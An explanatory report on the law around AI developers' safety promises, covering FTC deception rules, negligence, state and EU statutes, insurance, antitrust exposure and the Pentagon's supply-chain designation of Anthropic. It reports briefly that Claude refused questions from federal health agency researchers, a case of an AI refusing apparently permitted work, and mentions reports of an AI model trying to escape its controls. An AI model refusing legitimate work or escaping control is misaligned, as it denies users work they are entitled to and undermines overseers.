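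This rough calculation probably overstates how fast outsiders would catch up. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would have less to learn from if the frontier moved more slowly. They also have fewer advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to slow them through restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers. Under his plan, governments would hold the outsiders back, whatever the outsiders think of the American companies' promises. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, which would leave more time.

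Amodei also claims that good practices spread without any agreement. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join. Amodei says that once a few have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. A promise could plausibly change rivals' incentives this way, but he is describing his own company's success and gives no examples that can be checked. thezvi adds that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care about it.

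The record fits a limited version of Amodei's claim. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI and Google produced similar policies, and in 2026 Altman matched the promise about evaluators within a day. The three companies compete for many of the same researchers and customers, and for press attention. A Chinese developer that recruits at home and gives its models away has much less to lose when an applicant prefers Anthropic. No Chinese developer is known to have slowed its work or admitted outside evaluators because American companies promised to.

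## How law enforces, forbids or overrides AI developers' promises

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, OpenAI and Google had no contractual right to object. But public promises can have legal effects that no one agreed to. A regulator may treat a broken pledge as deceiving customers, and a court may judge one company's conduct by another's precautions. Customers may sue companies that promise to slow down together, and a government may penalise a supplier for limits it has promised to keep.

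### When a broken pledge counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against "deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. In a 1983 policy statement, it set out what it has to show:

- The company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers.
- Customers who took it that way were being reasonable.
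- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The FTC can win a deception case without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has brought many such cases over privacy. In 2011, for example, it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making some of it public.

Suppose an AI developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases an untested one. The claim was specific and false, and a hospital choosing a model might well have relied on it. A pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate is much harder to enforce, because it concerns the future, the company itself decides what is adequate, and many people who subscribe for coding help have never heard of it. The FTC presumes that customers care about a company's express claims, but the company can try to show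 that these subscribers did not.

A company can also change its pledge before it breaks it. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the seller of the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to pass on customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. An AI developer that announces a weaker safety policy and applies it only to later models is in a better legal position than Gateway was. A customer who had already paid for a year's subscription might have a complaint, but one who signed up after the announcement would not.

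Rivals get little help from these rules. Only the FTC can enforce section 5. A separate federal law, the Lanham Act, lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising, but the company must show that the advertising hurt its sales or reputation. A developer that slowed its own work because it believed a rival's promise has suffered a different kind of loss.

The usual remedy is also weak. A first case normally ends with no fine and an order, often lasting 20 years, to stop the deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its quickest route through the courts to recover customers' money. A slower route remains, but only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. Breaking an FTC order is much more expensive, so deception law does more to deter a company's second broken promise than its first.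 Facebook paid no fine when it settled its first case, but agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

### Other companies' precautions as evidence

Someone injured by an AI system may sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. To decide what care is reasonable, courts often look at what others in the same business do. If most developers check before releasing a model whether it can help build biological weapons, a developer that skipped the check may have to explain why, even if it never promised anything.

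Companies' practices matter more here than their statements. Sixteen companies had committed to protecting their model weights by July 2024, but researchers who scored them found little published evidence of how they did so. An injured person's lawyer would have to prove that companies commonly took this precaution, perhaps by obtaining their internal records.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

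B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the resulting loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so a reasonable company would adopt it. If four rivals have already done so, a company can hardly maintain that the safeguard was unaffordable or that nobody foresaw the danger.

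In 1932, Hand had decided the leading case on the limits of this kind of evidence. Two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs took shelter after radio forecasts warned of bad weather, but these two had no working receivers. The trial judge thought carrying a radio was almost universal on coastal tugs. Hand disagreed because only one tug company had clearly supplied them, but he still held the owners responsible. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

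An AI developer therefore cannot excuse itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless, and companies cannot set a low legal standard by agreeing on one. A court may also find that a precaution rivals took was unnecessary, so a plaintiff cannot win just by showing that they were more careful.

Negligence law applies only after somebody has been hurt, and the injured person must show that the missing precaution caused the harm. If a criminal used the model, the developer will probably blame the criminal. A cautious lawyer may also advise a company to promise less, because a plaintiff can ask a jury to consider that the company broke its own safety policy, even though courts do not usually treat such a policy as the legal standard.

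### Pledges that became statutes

Some of the companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul are now legally required to have them. California's SB 53 has imposed this duty since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

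| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties apply to | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Suppliers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Similar, with faster reporting of incidents | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model |
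| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 closes some of the gaps in deception law. A large developer must follow its published framework whether or not customers care about it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But the company still writes the framework, and it can raise its own danger threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

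These statutes apply to some developers that never signed a pledge. SB 53's main duties do not apply to a developer that earns less than $500 million, even if it gives away a powerful model. The EU's rules on systemic risk have no revenue threshold and apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, so a Chinese developer can have duties there without having promised anything.

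A company that refuses to sign the EU code must still obey the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta therefore has to demonstrate its compliance with the Act in some other way. A company that declined the White House commitments of 2023 had no corresponding duty.

The code's safety chapter also requires a signatory to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and forbids it to proceed if they are not. This resembles the promise made at Seoul and has the same weakness, because the signatory largely sets its own criteria. But a European regulator can now question those criteria, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models for breaching the AI Act.

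### Insurers as enforcers

The threat of a fine or lawsuit does little to deter a company that could not pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, and it would be better off financially taking the risk.

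Now suppose the law requires full insurance. The safeguard reduces the insurer's expected payments by $500 million a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by that amount, the developer gains $200 million by installing the safeguard. The insurer has a reason to check that the safeguard works, and can require the same safeguard as a condition of insuring a developer that never joined any pledge.

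No insurer is likely to cover a $100 billion loss alone. The American nuclear industry handles a similar problem by sharing the risk. Each operator must buy about $500 million of private cover for its site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has money at stake in the safety of the other operators' reactors. But the law caps the industry's liability, so operators have less reason to prevent a loss far above the cap.

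Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions don't reward developers for being careful, and chemical companies had the same problem with insurers after Bhopal. Insurance could enforce safety promises only if insurers could tell good safeguards from bad ones and developers needed the coverage.

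### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Competitors that limit what they sell can harm customers even if they mean well. When quarries A and B reduced winter production in the earlier example, the price of stone rose from 30 to 34. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can violate Section 1 even if it is unwritten or unenforceable.

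American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pacing agreement, which would limit how quickly products improve, might come under either approach. A court might examine it closely because it limits the speed of improvement and its purpose is safety. But a promise by competitors to withhold better products could look like an old-fashioned restriction on output.

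Even under the rule of reason, it is hard to defend a restraint on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not let competitors defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

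US prosecutors have already treated slower innovation as a possible antitrust harm. In 1969 the government sued the major carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, which would have made cars dirtier. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A pacing agreement among AI developers would also involve competitors agreeing to delay a technology, although it would be meant to make AI safer.

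Companies that make the same choice independently do not violate section 1. Anthropic might delay a model because its tests went badly, and OpenAI might then take longer over its own because it no longer feels rushed. Each would be acting in its own interest. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

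Antitrust law creates a problem for conditional commitments. An unconditional promise to slow down is legally safer, but rivals can benefit from it without slowing down themselves. A promise to slow down if rivals do gives them a reason to follow, but it also looks like an offer to collude, so it may be more likely to attract an antitrust investigation. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with inviting collusion after its chief executive used a public call with investors to explain how its prices would depend on what its only major rival did. The FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled the case.

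### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for AI subscriptions and want to represent other subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, which would make those subscriptions less valuable.

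The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They say Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind confirmed the agreement on the day the essay appeared. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

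Amodei had written in an essay that the government should mediate talks between developers, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs answer that no waiver exists. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

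That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company may ask for legal protection out of fear of an unjustified lawsuit, and Altman may have meant that OpenAI would act alone. The replies to Amodei were also vague. Musk's reply, "Dario is right," reads more like approval of an argument than a promise to restrain SpaceXAI.

Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private contact, not just a public exchange of views. Much then depends on what the companies discussed, since sharing methods for detecting dangerous behaviour would be very different from agreeing when to train the next model. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could use the court's powers to obtain emails and question witnesses.

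The plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the companies invented their safety concerns, and after the engineers' case they do not have to. They argue that antitrust law does not permit competitors to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". But they must still show that an agreement harmed them. Even if a product improved more slowly, they would have to separate the effect of any agreement from the effects of technical problems or each company's own caution.

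The plaintiffs ask for an injunction and triple damages. If an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Under American antitrust law, the plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one defendant. This gives a company reason to avoid even discussions it could probably defend.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reported that the case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October and that the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers. None of the allegations had been proved.

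### What developers can do without a waiver

If an antitrust waiver let today's strongest developers agree on how fast everyone should advance, they might use it to protect their lead over competitors while claiming to act for safety. A narrow waiver could reduce this risk by covering, for example, test results and accident reports, but not prices, customers or release dates.

Much of that cooperation may need no waiver. Under the rule of reason, companies can generally do joint safety research or develop common tests if they don't use the work to disguise a restriction on competition. They can also jointly ask Congress to regulate them, even if the regulation would hurt their competitors. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from properly sharing information about cyber threats. Reports of an AI model trying to escape its controls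 look similar to that kind of information. Companies that are unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it.

On this view, each developer can admit outside evaluators, publish their findings and adopt a common test without legal difficulty, but an agreement to limit the speed of AI development remains risky. Anthropic's promise covered only the evaluators, so it is less risky than such an agreement.

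The White House accord does not by itself give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval did not give them immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. A president's signature on a voluntary accord may discourage his own officials from bringing a case, but subscribers can still sue.

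The Defense Production Act might give AI developers a legal way to agree on the pace of AI development. It allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow its procedures a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical goods. To use it for AI, government lawyers would have to show that pacing development served national defence, which might be difficult while other officials were urging the military to adopt AI faster.

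### The Defense Department rejects Anthropic's limits

Anthropic said publicly that its models should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. To keep that commitment, it needed its customers to accept the same limits. The US Department of Defense accepted them for a time and then refused.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not the two uses that Anthropic opposed. Those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor block it by technical means. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth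 up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer later called Anthropic's demand "an operational veto". She also said the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about.

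Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a company's products from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was treating the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

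Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, one of his senior officials sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

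### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could choose from many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. The published wording allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI soon added language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard a few days before OpenAI's announcement.

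OpenAI thus obtained language on the same two subjects, but its limit on weapons depended largely on the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI also planned to rely on technical safeguards and its own staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these arrangements "safety theater", though OpenAI was a direct competitor that had just taken over some of Anthropic's business.

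As in the replacement model, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some military work but did not stop the department from obtaining similar capabilities. Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the list of counsel in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They could argue for Anthropic's position in court, but they had no authority to make their employers adopt it.

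### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately because different courts had jurisdiction over them. It won in California on 27 August and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
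| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Procedural errors | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

The rulings conflict largely because the statutes differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals judges did not dispute the California finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority held that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, did not require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did require a bad motive.

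The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. In one, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a federal health agency. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that the model might fail the military too, while the California court noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed to the department that the company had no objection.

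The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the government acted. The California judge concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech, citing their attacks on its "arrogance" and their continued attempts to work with it. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiation. Both explanations could be partly true, since Anthropic was negotiating over the same limits that it defended in public.

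### Promises built into the product

The appeals court's reading of the word "manipulate" could affect other developers. The supply chain statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this language to Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

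All leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. If training a model to refuse can count as manipulation, the department might be able to apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's safeguards. It has not done so, and the D.C. Circuit required a reasonable national security concern as well as the ability to alter a product. Still, developers now have a legal reason to hesitate before making a promise more credible by building it into a model.

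MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials similarly argued that no company could ensure its products were developed safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. The government can answer that commanders need to know whether a system will work before they rely on it in battle. That is a good reason to test a model or buy a different one, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude, unless the contractor's work also depends on Claude doing something it might refuse.

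Even the California ruling does not require the department to accept Anthropic's terms, and the judge wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. The dispute is over what more the government may do to a company that refuses to drop its limits. Keeping a promise can mean losing an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A developer willing to lose the agreement might still give up its limits to avoid that larger loss.

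Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the California court's injunction still blocks the broader restrictions, but the department can direct contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic said after the August ruling that it was pleased and remained focused on working with the government. In September, the department's spokesman said the appeals court had completely validated its position.

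Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, considers the chances better than usual because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote.
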